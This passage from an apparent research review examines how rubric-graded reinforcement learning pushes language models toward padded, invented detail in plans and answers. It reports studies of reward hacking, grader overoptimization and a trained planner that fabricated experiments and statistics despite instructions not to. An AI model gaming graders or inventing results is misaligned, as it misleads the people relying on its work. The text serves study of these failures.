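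Even a perfect fact-checker would pass Plan B's monitoring tools, because looking them up can't show whether naming them changes what the engineer does.

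## How training turns these weaknesses into padded plans

The argument's third and fourth premises are about training. The third is that invented detail is easier to produce than sound detail, and the fourth is that models come across the easier kind during training, which then makes it more common.

### Invent, omit or work it out

A small model, which is the report's own illustration, shows when a made-up threshold raises a plan's expected score. The threshold earns $w$ points if it passes. With probability $q$ the grader catches it, and the plan then scores $L$ points less than it would have with no threshold at all. Inventing beats leaving the threshold out whenever

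$$(1-q)\,w - qL > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q < \frac{w}{w+L}$$

Take $w = 1$. If $L = 4$, inventing a detail increases expected reward only when the grader catches fewer than one invention in five. If $L = 1$, the threshold is one in two. If $L = 0$, inventing increases expected reward at any $q$ below 1, so even a grader that catches 99 inventions out of 100 leaves a small expected reward for inventing.

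$L$ is easy to overestimate because it is a net loss. Suppose the rubric for the slow checkout gives 2 points for naming a threshold and deducts 2 for a figure with no basis. An invented threshold that is caught still earns the 2 points for naming one, so the deduction only cancels them and $L$ is zero. The deduction would have to be 4 points for $L$ to equal $w$.

The formula is a form of the rule that Chow published in 1970 for when a classifier should decline to answer. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested that rule on a small model solving school mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost points. The model was right 70.1% of the time before training, so answering should score better on average than "I don't know" as long as the penalty is below 0.701/0.299, or about 2.3. The model kept answering in one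 run with a penalty of about 3, and almost stopped in two runs with a penalty of about 9. The switch came at a somewhat higher penalty than the rule predicts, probably because the model's answers improved during training, which raised the average score from answering.

A planner with access to records can instead work out the threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments on code have the same structure. A model reads a Python function and either calls it correct, which earns a reward of $b$ without any check, or calls it buggy and gives an input on which it fails, which earns $r$ if a test confirms the failure. Calling a buggy function correct is a bluff that always earns $b$. If a fraction $p$ of the model's counterexamples work, an honest attempt earns $pr$ on average, so training should favour honesty when $pr > b$.

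A specificity requirement for plans usually gives the same credit for an invented threshold as for one taken from the records, so $r = b$, and the honest attempt loses to invention whenever it can fail. A planner that finds a sound threshold 60% of the time would need 1.67 times as much credit for a sound threshold as for an invented one. This ratio depends on the training algorithm. Bottman and Oblomkov subtract the group's mean score but don't divide by its standard deviation, and they calculate that dividing would reduce the required ratio to 1 for one of their models.

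Their results fit the comparison well, at least for small models (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters). In seven conditions covering logic puzzles, code and mathematics, no run that began with $pr$ above $b$ ended with the model collapsing into the unchecked answer. In most conditions, runs that began with $pr$ well below $b$ did collapse.

The researchers compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start. In nine matched pairs of runs just below the threshold, five of the runs with a checker ended honest, while all nine lottery runs collapsed. The checker rewarded only valid attempts, so the model got better at them, and in some runs honest attempts earned more reward than the bluff before they could die out. A grader without latency records is closer to the lottery, so a planner gains nothing by learning to read such records.

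The collapsed models still encoded which cases were true. On one of the logic tasks, a simple classifier that the researchers had fitted to a model's internal activations before training still separated true from false cases in all ten models that collapsed.

These tasks had two possible verdicts and an exact checker, while a plan has hundreds of phrases and usually no checker. The comparison of payoffs should still apply to plans, but its neat threshold probably won't.

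Sound detail is also rarer to begin with when the planner lacks the knowledge to supply it. Suppose that of 16 sampled plans for the checkout, one takes its threshold from a figure in the task description, five invent one, and ten have none. If the grader credits every threshold equally and training raises the share of plans with a threshold to 90%, the share with an invented threshold rises from 31% to 75%, and the share with a sound one rises from 6% to 15%. Both kinds become 2.4 times as common, so invented thresholds end up in most plans because they were more common before training, not because training favored them.

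### Rubrics that pay for presence

$L$ is close to zero in most rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues separate presence-based criteria, which a text meets by containing something, from absence-based ones, which penalize errors or unwanted content. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from the rubrics for 500 medical prompts, about 26 per prompt. They then compared a 7-billion-parameter model before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the stronger of the two they used.

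| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Follows a style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence-based** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
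| Is factually correct | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Leaves something out | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence-based** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

With 26 criteria per prompt, an average criterion has a little under 4% of the weight, so all the correctness checks together weigh about as much as one ordinary criterion. An answer fails "contains no medically incorrect statements" at the first error, and later errors don't lower its score on that criterion any further. The untrained model's answers already failed the correctness criteria nearly two thirds of the time, so further mistakes often carried no extra penalty.

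Made-up details can't satisfy every presence-based criterion, though. About half the weight is on specific facts, such as why blood becomes more dilute in pregnancy, and a made-up fact won't match. For these criteria, the rubric rewards making many statements so that some match, since those that don't match lose no points. The gains are roughly what one would expect if training picked up the easiest points first. Disclaimers rose by 35 points, topic mentions by 23 and lists by 18, while specific facts rose by only 12.5. Style rose least, but the model already met more than half of those criteria.

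Mahmoud and colleagues then asked the three models that had checked their graders' verdicts to compare answers from before and after training. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

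The judges without a rubric still had instructions to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it partly determines the result.

The factual correctness scale counts errors rather than measuring the share of claims that are wrong, so scores can fall when answers get longer, even if the error rate stays the same. The answers nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones. Across checkpoints of the same run, answers to the same prompt that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the correlation with the share of claims that were incorrect was practically zero (−0.008). The model seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it said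 more. An engineer following a plan still meets twice as many false details when the plan doubles in length at the same error rate.

This evidence comes from medical answers, with a similar but weaker pattern in science, and none of the answers is a plan. Mahmoud and colleagues call the link between presence-based criteria and lower quality correlational, and suggest testing it by changing the criteria's weights. They also trained only once in each configuration. The damage was smaller on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations. There, the same trained model's overall quality fell by only 0.24 points, and the judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model on 57% of the prompts where a majority picked a winner. Mahmoud and colleagues connect the smaller effects with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to absence-based criteria. But those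 rubrics weren't used in training and these judges never saw them, so the rubrics can't explain why the judges disliked the answers less.

### Changing only the reward

In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closer to the missing experiment. They trained copies of the same model on the same 4,000 prompts and changed only the reward. The first reward measured coverage, the share of a rubric's key points that the answer included, and did not penalize unsupported claims. The second was given only if a supplied document or reliable general knowledge supported every sentence in the answer, so a single invented claim reduced it to zero. The third combined the two, with half the reward for full support, 40% for coverage and 10% for beating the untrained model's answer in a direct comparison.

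| Qwen3-4B | Answers with every claim supported | Coverage of key points | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| Reward for coverage only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 |
| Reward for support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
| Mixed reward | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 |

In the invent-or-omit model, the coverage reward sets $L$ to zero, and the number of claims more than doubled. The support reward makes $L$ large and gives no credit for content, and the number of claims fell. In early runs with a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, answers shrank so fast that the researchers had to add a minimum length. Its final results followed the same pattern, with 19.4 claims per answer before training, 34.5 under the coverage reward and 8.6 under the support reward.

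This is good evidence that the reward caused the change, because nothing else differed. It doesn't show that the coverage reward made individual claims less reliable, since an answer with more claims has more chances to contain an unsupported one. If each claim in the untrained model's answers had the same independent chance of support, that chance would be about 91%, since $0.91^{16}$ is about 0.21. At the same rate, only about 3% of answers with 36 claims would be fully supported, but the actual figure was 9.7%. The calculation is crude because some questions are much harder than others, but Wang, Yang and colleagues also report that support for individual claims changed much less during training than the other measures.

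In both studies, which used different models, rewarding content without penalizing errors produced more unsupported or incorrect claims, in roughly the same proportion to sound claims as before. The example of the 16 plans shows the same pattern, so the third premise matters mostly through its effect on the starting mix of true and invented details. A planner that seldom invents details will pad its plans mostly with true statements, but if it invents five thresholds for every one it looks up, training will add more of both in about that ratio.

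### How quickly training finds a weakness

The fourth premise also needs training to notice that a detail pays. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL to watch this happen. Ordinary graders have many biases at once and nobody knows the true quality of an answer, so it's hard to tell when a rising score stops being earned. CHERRL uses two judges. The first scores the answer against the rubric, and the second checks only for one chosen feature, which earns a bonus of half a point on top of a score between 0 and 1:

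$$\text{reward} = \text{rubric score} + 0.5 \times (\text{1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0})$$

The bonus never depends on quality, so $q = 0$ and adding the feature always increases the reward. The features were specific words, a friendly or blessing tone, praise of the answer itself, and a rigid three-part format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two tasks, medical conversations from HealthBench and instruction following from VerInstruct. They counted exploitation as starting at the step when the two scores had diverged and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

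| Task | Rewarded feature | Exploitation begins | Odds ratio with success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Specific words | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Specific words | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | Not observed | – |
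| HealthBench | Format | Not observed | – |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value of 1 means it was equally common in both. Features that appeared at least as often in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones tended to spread early, presumably because training reinforced them along with whatever made those answers successful. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers, so its bonus had to outweigh their lower scores.

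Two of the eight biases went unexploited throughout training. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that the features were too rare in those tasks for the model to come across them. This is plausible because GRPO can only reinforce what the model samples. With groups of 16 answers, a feature that occurs in one answer in a thousand will appear in under 2% of groups, while one that occurs in a tenth of answers will appear in 81%.

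Once exploitation had begun, its speed depended on how easily the model could produce the feature. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for each feature directly, it produced the specific words every time, the tone 99% of the time, self-praise 95% of the time and the format 66% of the time. The format spread much more slowly than the others. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1 made exploitation start earlier, at step 70 instead of step 133 for specific words on HealthBench, but it did not make the format spread faster afterwards.

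The exploitation hurt the model's HealthBench score. Training without a bonus raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Training with the bonuses for words and tone raised it slightly, but less than training without a bonus.

The odds-ratio explanation is less secure than it looks in the table. It is based on six runs, and changing the size of the bonus shifted the starting step but barely changed the ratios. In one extra run with a larger bonus, the format had a ratio of 0.95, higher than the ratio for specific words on HealthBench in the main experiment, yet its exploitation began at step 262 rather than 91.

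CHERRL didn't include a bias toward detail, so applying its results to plans is a prediction. Invented thresholds seem likely to rank near the top of the table. A model can easily write a three-digit number. Detailed plans are often better, so thresholds should appear in good plans at least as often as in bad ones. Invention also isn't rare, since about a third of the answers in Naboulsi's experiments contained a fabricated citation even without a request for one. This frequency matters because a planner that almost never writes an unsupported number might finish training without learning that such numbers raise its reward.

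### Detail the model had left out

A defender of graded training could accept all this and still argue that most of the added detail is real. Language models often give short, general answers when they could give better ones, and requiring detail may bring out what they already know.

There is decent evidence for this. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the stronger grader, the model's HealthBench score rose from 0.21 to 0.32. Doctors wrote that benchmark's rubrics, and some criteria deduct points. The coverage reward in *From Refuse to Richness* raised results on a separate benchmark, not used in training, from 12.6% to 15.9%, even as fully supported answers became rarer. The support reward lowered results on the same benchmark to 9.0%, so penalizing unsupported claims alone seems to have suppressed useful content as well as invented claims.

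The clearest case is in mathematics. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) studies solutions that jump to the right answer without valid reasoning. After training on rubric scores, these jumps fell from 175 to 50 and unverified assumptions fell from 213 to 167, while the solutions grew longer. Much of the added text was evidently reasoning that the earlier solutions had skipped, although it also introduced more minor flaws. The paper argues that the model wasn't using length to game the grader, because longer solutions were less likely to be correct. That argument is weak, because the training grader could still have rewarded length. The fall in unjustified jumps is better evidence that the model wasn't gaming the grader.

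Mahmoud and colleagues also put the rubric into the untrained model's prompt, and its score on the medical prompts rose from 0.25 to 0.75, about twice what training achieved at any point. This does not show that the model could already supply the material and only had to learn to include it, because half of the rubric's weight is on criteria that state specific facts. A model given the criterion "states that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass" can copy the point even if it could not have produced it unaided.

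The objection is strongest where the planner already has the relevant facts, either from what it learned before training or from the task description. A proof contains everything needed to check it, so $q$ can be high, and much of medicine is in the textbooks that models learn from. A plan for the slow checkout needs both kinds of knowledge. Training could well bring out the useful instruction to compare query times from before and after Tuesday's release, because any model that knows how engineers diagnose slow services could write it. But training can't supply last month's 95th percentile if the planner has never seen the records, and a rubric that requires a threshold will still give credit for one.

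Even when the added detail is true, it may be as useless as the names of Plan B's monitoring tools. Conciseness fell sharply in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that much of what training added was accurate enough but of little use to the reader. Only experiments with plans can settle whether such detail helps or hinders someone carrying one out.

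## What experiments on graded and executed plans show

Goel and colleagues come closest to testing the whole argument on plans. They trained a planner under a specificity requirement, tracked its scores with two graders, and asked experts to compare its plans with those of the untrained model. Nobody carried out the plans, so evidence on execution has to come from other studies.

### A planner graded by a copy of itself

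The planner was Qwen-3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, which wrote a research plan for a stated goal. The goals came from published papers because it is hard to get experts to write thousands of them. Llama-4-Maverick read each paper and drafted up to three goals, each with 15 rubric items and a reference solution that summarized the work reported in the paper. Claude 4 Sonnet cut the rubrics to ten items and helped select one goal per paper. This gave 6,872 training goals in machine learning, and GRPO compared eight plans for each goal. The researchers trained two more planners the same way, one on medical papers and one on preprints from eight quantitative subjects.

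The grader was a frozen copy of Qwen-3-30B from before training. It held an advantage over the planner because it had the rubric and the reference solution, while the planner had only the goal. It is easier to check a plan for a stopping rule than to realize that the plan needs one. In the tool-documentation task that produced DocRefine, about half of the rubric items tested requirements that the goal didn't state, so the planner had to guess them.

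For each rubric item, the grader looked at the relevant part of the plan and listed any of seven guidelines that it violated:

1. It handles everything the item asks for.
2. It gives a detailed, specific solution, with no vague terms.
3. It has no important flaws that the planner overlooked.
4. It has a well-justified rationale, including why simpler options wouldn't do.
5. It uses no more money or effort than necessary.
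6. It raises no ethical issues.
7. It is consistent with the rest of the plan.

The grader applied the guidelines only to parts of the plan that bore on a rubric item, so it usually didn't penalize a component that matched no item. This weakened the fourth and fifth guidelines, which would otherwise be a good defense against ungrounded thresholds and needless components.

In early experiments, the plans grew much longer during training. Goel and colleagues blame length bias and the better odds that a longer plan touches on more rubric items. They responded with a limit of 750 words for the final plan, although the planner could reason at greater length beforehand. The reward became

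$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{items satisfied}}{\text{items in the rubric}} - \text{penalty}$$

where the penalty is 1 if the plan exceeds the limit or lacks the required format. A plan that satisfies six of ten items earns 0.6 within the limit and −0.4 beyond it, so going over never pays. The limit doesn't stop a planner from fitting more names and figures into the same 750 words, however.

### Where the two graders' scores diverged

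During development, Goel and colleagues also had Claude 4 Sonnet grade plans for a separate set of goals. Claude was the held-out grader, meaning its scores were not used in the reward.

| Score | Training grader (Qwen-3-30B) | Held-out grader (Claude 4 Sonnet) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | Keeps rising | Diverges from about step 120 |
| Specificity | Keeps rising | Stops improving after about step 140 |
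| Cost and effort efficiency | Rises | Falls |

The published description of the cost-efficiency results appears to contain a slip. The chart's caption assigns dashed lines to Qwen and solid lines to Claude, but the sentence on cost efficiency reverses them. For the cost-efficiency row, the table follows the model names in that sentence, not its line styles. This reading fits the paper's discussion of limitations, which attributes the growing complexity of the plans to Qwen's poor grading of cost. It also fits the later scores from a jury of three stronger models, which rated the trained planner below the untrained one on cost efficiency.

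At the start, the plans violated the specificity guideline more often than any other. Both graders' specificity scores improved for well over 100 steps, so much of the early gain was probably real. After that, Qwen's scores kept rising but Claude's did not. The main text describes Claude's score as no longer improving, while an appendix describes it as decreasing. Goel and colleagues read some of the later plans, found "more superfluous details" in them, and suggest that these may have misled the Qwen grader into giving higher scores. They kept the checkpoint from step 100, where Claude's overall score was best.

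The divergence in scores looks like overoptimization, but the curves can't show its cause. The late plans may have contained invented detail that Qwen credited and Claude didn't. They may also have become so dense that Claude rated them as unclear. Deleting the suspect details from the late plans and regrading them with both models would help separate these explanations, but the study reports no such test.

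Claude may also be an unreliable grader. In comparisons of whole plans, it agreed with the majority of human experts on only 50.0% of goals, against 75.3% for GPT-5-Thinking. But the curves are based on rubric grading, where Claude's agreement with the experts fell between that of GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models were far stricter than the experts, passing only 22% to 49% of the items that the experts passed.

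Some of the study's other runs show that plans can become more detailed without more padding. Developers often add a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving too far from the original, partly to limit overoptimization. Removing this penalty from the training of a smaller planner, Qwen-3-4B, raised the share of rubric items that Claude passed from 23.3% to 29.7%. Goel and colleagues read through the resulting plans and found more specific details and fewer unsupported claims. With the penalty in place, the specificity score Claude gave the plans got worse as training went on. Reading through plans is weak evidence, but the scores from Claude, the held-out grader, supported the same conclusion here.

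The smaller planner also peaked later than the 30B planner, at step 200 instead of step 100, even though the same model graded both. A stopping point that works for one planner may therefore not suit another.

### An early plan and two late ones

Goel and colleagues print plans for the tool-documentation task from several points in training. Claude graded each of them against the same ten items.

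| Planner | Items passed by Claude |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 4 |
| Step 40 | 3 |
| Step 100 (DocRefine) | 6 |
| Step 180 | 2 |
| Step 260 | 1 |

The score for a single plan is very noisy. GPT-5-Thinking was the best planner in the study's benchmark by a clear margin, but only four items of its plan for this task passed Claude's grading. The content of the plans is more informative than their total scores.

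The step-40 plan sorts mismatches between a tool and its documentation into three kinds: misread parameters, outputs that differ from the description, and silent failures. It has no numerical thresholds. It calls for testing the system by measuring how often models succeed with the tools before and after an update. An engineer would know what to measure but would still have to choose the tools and the number of calls.

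In the step-260 plan, invented results have largely replaced that instruction. The plan reports a trial on 120 tools with more than 30 million calls, in which the failure rate fell by 34% (p < 0.01). It also reports that five annotators rated the new documentation 4.2 out of 5 and the old 2.3. It includes about a dozen such results and a claim that the code and model weights are public. None of this happened, because the planner only wrote text.

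The step-180 plan is halfway through the change. In one line, the engineer is asked to track 50 tools over six months and to show a 41% average gain in accuracy. She could follow the instruction to track the tools, but specifying the 41% gain fixes the finding in advance.

An invented 34% reduction doesn't narrow the engineer's choices, and it could lead her to skip the test if she believes it. Under a 750-word limit, it also takes up space that could have held instructions for running the test.

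The planner's prompt told it not to claim any experiments or results. The seven guidelines don't repeat this ban, so the reward enforced it only if the grader treated an invented result as a flaw. An invented result could never contradict the rubric items either, because the model that wrote them was instructed to avoid specific outcome numbers. That instruction was sensible, since no planner can predict a result.

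Some of the detail in the late plans would change what an engineer builds, for better or worse. The step-180 plan has two details an engineer could build on. It calls for checking syntax with fixed rules and meaning with a language model, and it gives a sample correction that adds a missing `timeout` parameter with its default value and the error it can raise.

The step-260 plan includes a rule that would reject many of the corrections the system is meant to make. The plan lists optional parameters missing from the documentation among the gaps to repair. To guard against invented corrections, it then proposes checking whether a parameter appears in more than 80% of successful calls. Callers often leave optional parameters out, so many valid ones would fail this check.

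All of these plans are for a single task, which the researchers chose as an illustration. They show that late training can produce invented results even when the prompt forbids them, but the researchers didn't count such results across their test goals, so the study can't tell us how often this happens.

### What experts thought of the step-100 plans

For the main evaluation, Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners. The experts compared plans by the untrained model and the step-100 model for 100 research goals. Three experts judged the plans for each goal, with 45 minutes allotted per judgment, or 225 hours in total. They stated their preferences before seeing the rubric.

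| Question | Trained model's plan preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan would be more useful to an average graduate student? | 70.0% |
| Which better addresses the goal's requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which proposes the more thorough investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to execute? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with fewer unnecessary steps? | 36.4% |

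The overall preference has a margin of error of 5.3 points. If the other margins are similar, the result for clarity is only just below an even split, and the result for feasibility is well below it. The average usefulness score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10.

All three experts favored the trained model on 31 goals and the untrained model on 2. This adds little to the 70% figure. If each expert had independently favored the trained model with a probability of 70%, regardless of the goal, all three would have favored it on about 34 goals in 100 ($0.7^3 \approx 0.34$) and the untrained model on about 3 ($0.3^3 \approx 0.03$). The experts evidently favored the trained model in general, without agreeing much about which goals it had handled better.

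The clarity result bears most directly on pseudo-specificity. Experts judged which plan made it clearer what to do, how and why. The wording of the question, which included a warning against vagueness and unsupported claims, was close to that of the specificity guideline. By step 100, training had raised the specificity score under both graders, but the experts found the plans, if anything, slightly less clear.

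The trained model may have proposed more work in roughly the same space, leaving fewer words to explain each part. Given the result on feasibility, this is more likely than the added details simply not helping. The experts' comments give it some support. They noted that the trained model's plans often included more rigorous tests, while the untrained model's plans were simpler but often vague or in breach of a stated constraint. Goel and colleagues suspect that the trained model's plans are complex because Qwen did not reward economy.

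One of the smaller experiments removed the specificity guideline along with the other six. The researchers trained a second copy of Qwen-3-4B on the ten rubric items alone, and three LLM judges compared its plans with those of the copy trained on both the items and the guidelines. They judged the plans from the copy trained with guidelines clearer to execute in 74.8% of comparisons, but more feasible in only 28.6%. Because all seven guidelines were removed together, the difference can't be attributed to the specificity guideline. Still, the plans were less feasible with the guidelines, even though one guideline was for saving effort. The clarity figure is somewhat doubtful, since these judges matched the experts' majority on clarity only 50% to 66% of the time.

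### How far the automatic scores can be trusted

Most of the study's other results come from the jury of GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. On machine-learning goals, the average share of rubric items the jury passed rose from 25.6% to 31.4%. The experts were much more lenient, but the share they passed rose by a similar amount, from 73.8% to 79.8%.

On individual goals, the agreement was weaker. The jury's majority preferred the same plan as the experts' majority 69.2% of the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts such a figure for lucky matches:

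$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Both the jury and the experts preferred the trained model in most comparisons, so they would have agreed about 56% of the time by chance. Kappa was 0.297, so their agreement was about 30% of the way from chance to perfect. The experts' own votes differed a good deal from one another, which probably explains part of the shortfall. Goel and colleagues conclude that the automatic grades are noisy for a single plan but useful in aggregate. That is a fair summary for judging whether plans improved overall, but it is less reassuring for training, where each update depends on small differences between eight plans for one goal.

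The same judge could also reach opposite verdicts depending on whether it graded plans against a rubric or compared them directly. On medical goals, Claude passed 43.5% of the rubric items for the model trained on medical papers and 38.8% for the untrained model, but it chose the trained model's plan in only 28.5% of direct comparisons. The same reversal occurred on the preprints, where the rubric score rose from 24.1% to 27.9% with training, but Claude chose the trained model's plan only 29.3% of the time. Mahmoud and colleagues' judges also reversed their verdicts when they no longer had the rubric, so this isn't limited to plans. The other two judges preferred the trained models' plans in both fields. Nobody knows which plans human experts would have preferred, because they judged only machine learning plans.

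### Better plans that are also more complicated

The case for this training is that the experts preferred the trained model's plans by a wide margin and considered them more thorough. The gains also carried over to other fields, since the planner trained on medical papers improved by 15% on machine-learning goals. Llama-3.1-8B, whose plans were very vague at first, benefited most. Requiring specificity fixes a real fault in a model like that, and the jury's average score for its plans rose from 4.9% to 18.5% as it learned to explain its choices.

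A critic can reply that the plans contained more unnecessary steps and were no clearer, and that the training grader did not detect this drawback. Both descriptions are accurate, and which matters more depends on who carries out the plan. Goel and colleagues note that practitioners can filter out the unnecessary steps, and a graduate student with a supervisor probably would. A coding agent rewarded for following its plan closely has less incentive to skip any steps.

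A plan can be needlessly complex without being pseudo-specific, because an unnecessary experiment can still come with exact instructions that guide the work. The experts' ratings therefore don't establish that the step-100 plans were full of pseudo-specific detail, though DocRefine shows that such plans could contain some. The experts never saw the plans from steps 180 and 260, where the invented results appear. The evidence that those plans were worse comes from Claude's scores and the researchers' own reading.

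### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

The experts were forecasting research outcomes. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested forecasts of this kind in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* by paying researchers to carry out the projects. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea for a project on language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper, and 58 expert reviewers then scored the projects. Neither the researchers nor the reviewers knew whether an idea came from a human or the agent.

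An earlier study had already collected scores for the same ideas as written proposals. All scores are out of 10.

| Score | Human ideas, before → after | Change | AI ideas, before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 |

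Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more on all four measures. The AI ideas led before execution and trailed afterwards, although with only 43 projects the final difference isn't statistically significant. Poor execution doesn't explain the fall, because reviewers rated the two groups almost equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. In most cases, scores before execution correlated only weakly with later scores, and for excitement about AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative.

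This is strong evidence that expert readers can overrate a model's proposal by a wide margin, but it doesn't show that detail misled them. The human and AI ideas differed in many ways besides their detail, and Si and colleagues didn't vary detail separately. To isolate its effect, they would have had to give some researchers a detailed version of an idea and others a plainer version. The AI ideas also came from a general-purpose model, not from a planner trained under a specificity requirement. The reviewers read different things at the two stages, first a proposal and then a paper with its code and results.

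The study's rules may have hidden some of the harm that bad detail can do. The researchers had to keep the core method but could change experimental details such as datasets and baselines. Ungrounded detail is likely to appear in those parts of a plan, and an expert who saw that a proposed dataset was unsuitable could replace it before it did any damage. Vagueness also caused trouble. One researcher found the assigned idea so vague that they had to invent the method, and Si and colleagues dropped that project.

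The result only somewhat weakens the experts' forecast in Goel's study. Those experts compared two models' plans, so a general tendency to overrate AI proposals would have affected their view of both. It would distort the comparison only if they overrated the trained model's plans more, which is possible but untested.

### Texts that outscore tested work

A method that has worked in practice can score below a plan that nobody has tried. Goel and colleagues' reference solutions summarized methods that researchers had carried out and published, and the rubrics came from the same papers. Claude passed 24.1% of the rubric items for these summaries and 29.7% for the trained Qwen-3-4B's plans. The lower score may have been fair, because Llama-4-Maverick had left important details and reasons out of the summaries, which would have made them hard to follow. But the scores didn't reflect whether a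 method had already worked in practice.

Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, report a blind comparison of 26 pairs. Each pair contained two versions of a research idea, one that researchers had carried out and a rewrite that nobody had tested. A judge who read only the final texts rated the rewrite higher in ten pairs, and letting the judge retrieve other material didn't prevent this. The finding is modest because the rewrite wasn't rated higher in the other 16 pairs, and some of the ten rewrites might have worked better than the executed versions if anyone had tried them.

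Rewriting can also raise a score with very little compute. In *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (Zhang, 2026), a small model with 3 billion parameters generated, refined and graded research ideas. The rubric emphasized specific methods and datasets, complete baselines and metrics, and clear implementation. Unrefined ideas averaged 3.9 out of 10, and none counted as strong. Refining all of them raised the average to 6.4. Judges from other model families broadly confirmed the improvement on a sample of 72 items.

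The refined ideas may well be easier to carry out, because a researcher needs to know which dataset and baseline to use. But the model ran no experiments between the two versions, so it had no new evidence about which dataset or baseline was right. Zhang acknowledges this limit and doesn't treat the scores as a substitute for execution.

People who carry out a plan can repair it as they go, as Si's researchers did when they changed experimental details. Coding agents seem less dependable at this. In Hirzel and Jabbarvand's runs, an agent with a subpar plan did worse than an agent with no plan, which would be hard to explain if the agent had ignored or corrected the bad instructions. An executor therefore can't be counted on to make bad detail harmless, though the comparison covers whole plans and doesn't show how much harm a single invented threshold would do.

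## Tests and remedies

A developer who can't rely on the executor to repair a padded plan has to keep the padding out. The easiest way to try is to limit length, as Goel and colleagues did with their 750-word cap.

### What a length penalty did to a small model

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, measured what else changes when training discourages long answers. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO on general prompts. The reward was a reward model's score minus a charge for length:

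$$\text{reward} = \text{score} - \lambda \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

They trained models with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each value. Then they tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. On TriviaQA, each model wrote its own answer and stated how likely that answer was to be right.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
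|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended and did not change MMLU accuracy, but the model became more confident on TriviaQA while getting more questions wrong. Training without the penalty barely changed TriviaQA confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. They are statistically significant at $\lambda = 8$ and mostly borderline at $\lambda = 4$.

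Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. When a correction removes the reward for one feature, training exploits another that the reward model scores highly. They suggest that a model trained to be brief drops its hedges, which add words and tend to lower its score. That would explain the rise in confidence, though they didn't test directly whether training had increased the reliance on confidence. Dropped hedges explain the fall in accuracy less well. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, and 15 of those 19 points came from the fall in accuracy. The experiment covers only one model, one reward model and one set of prompts.

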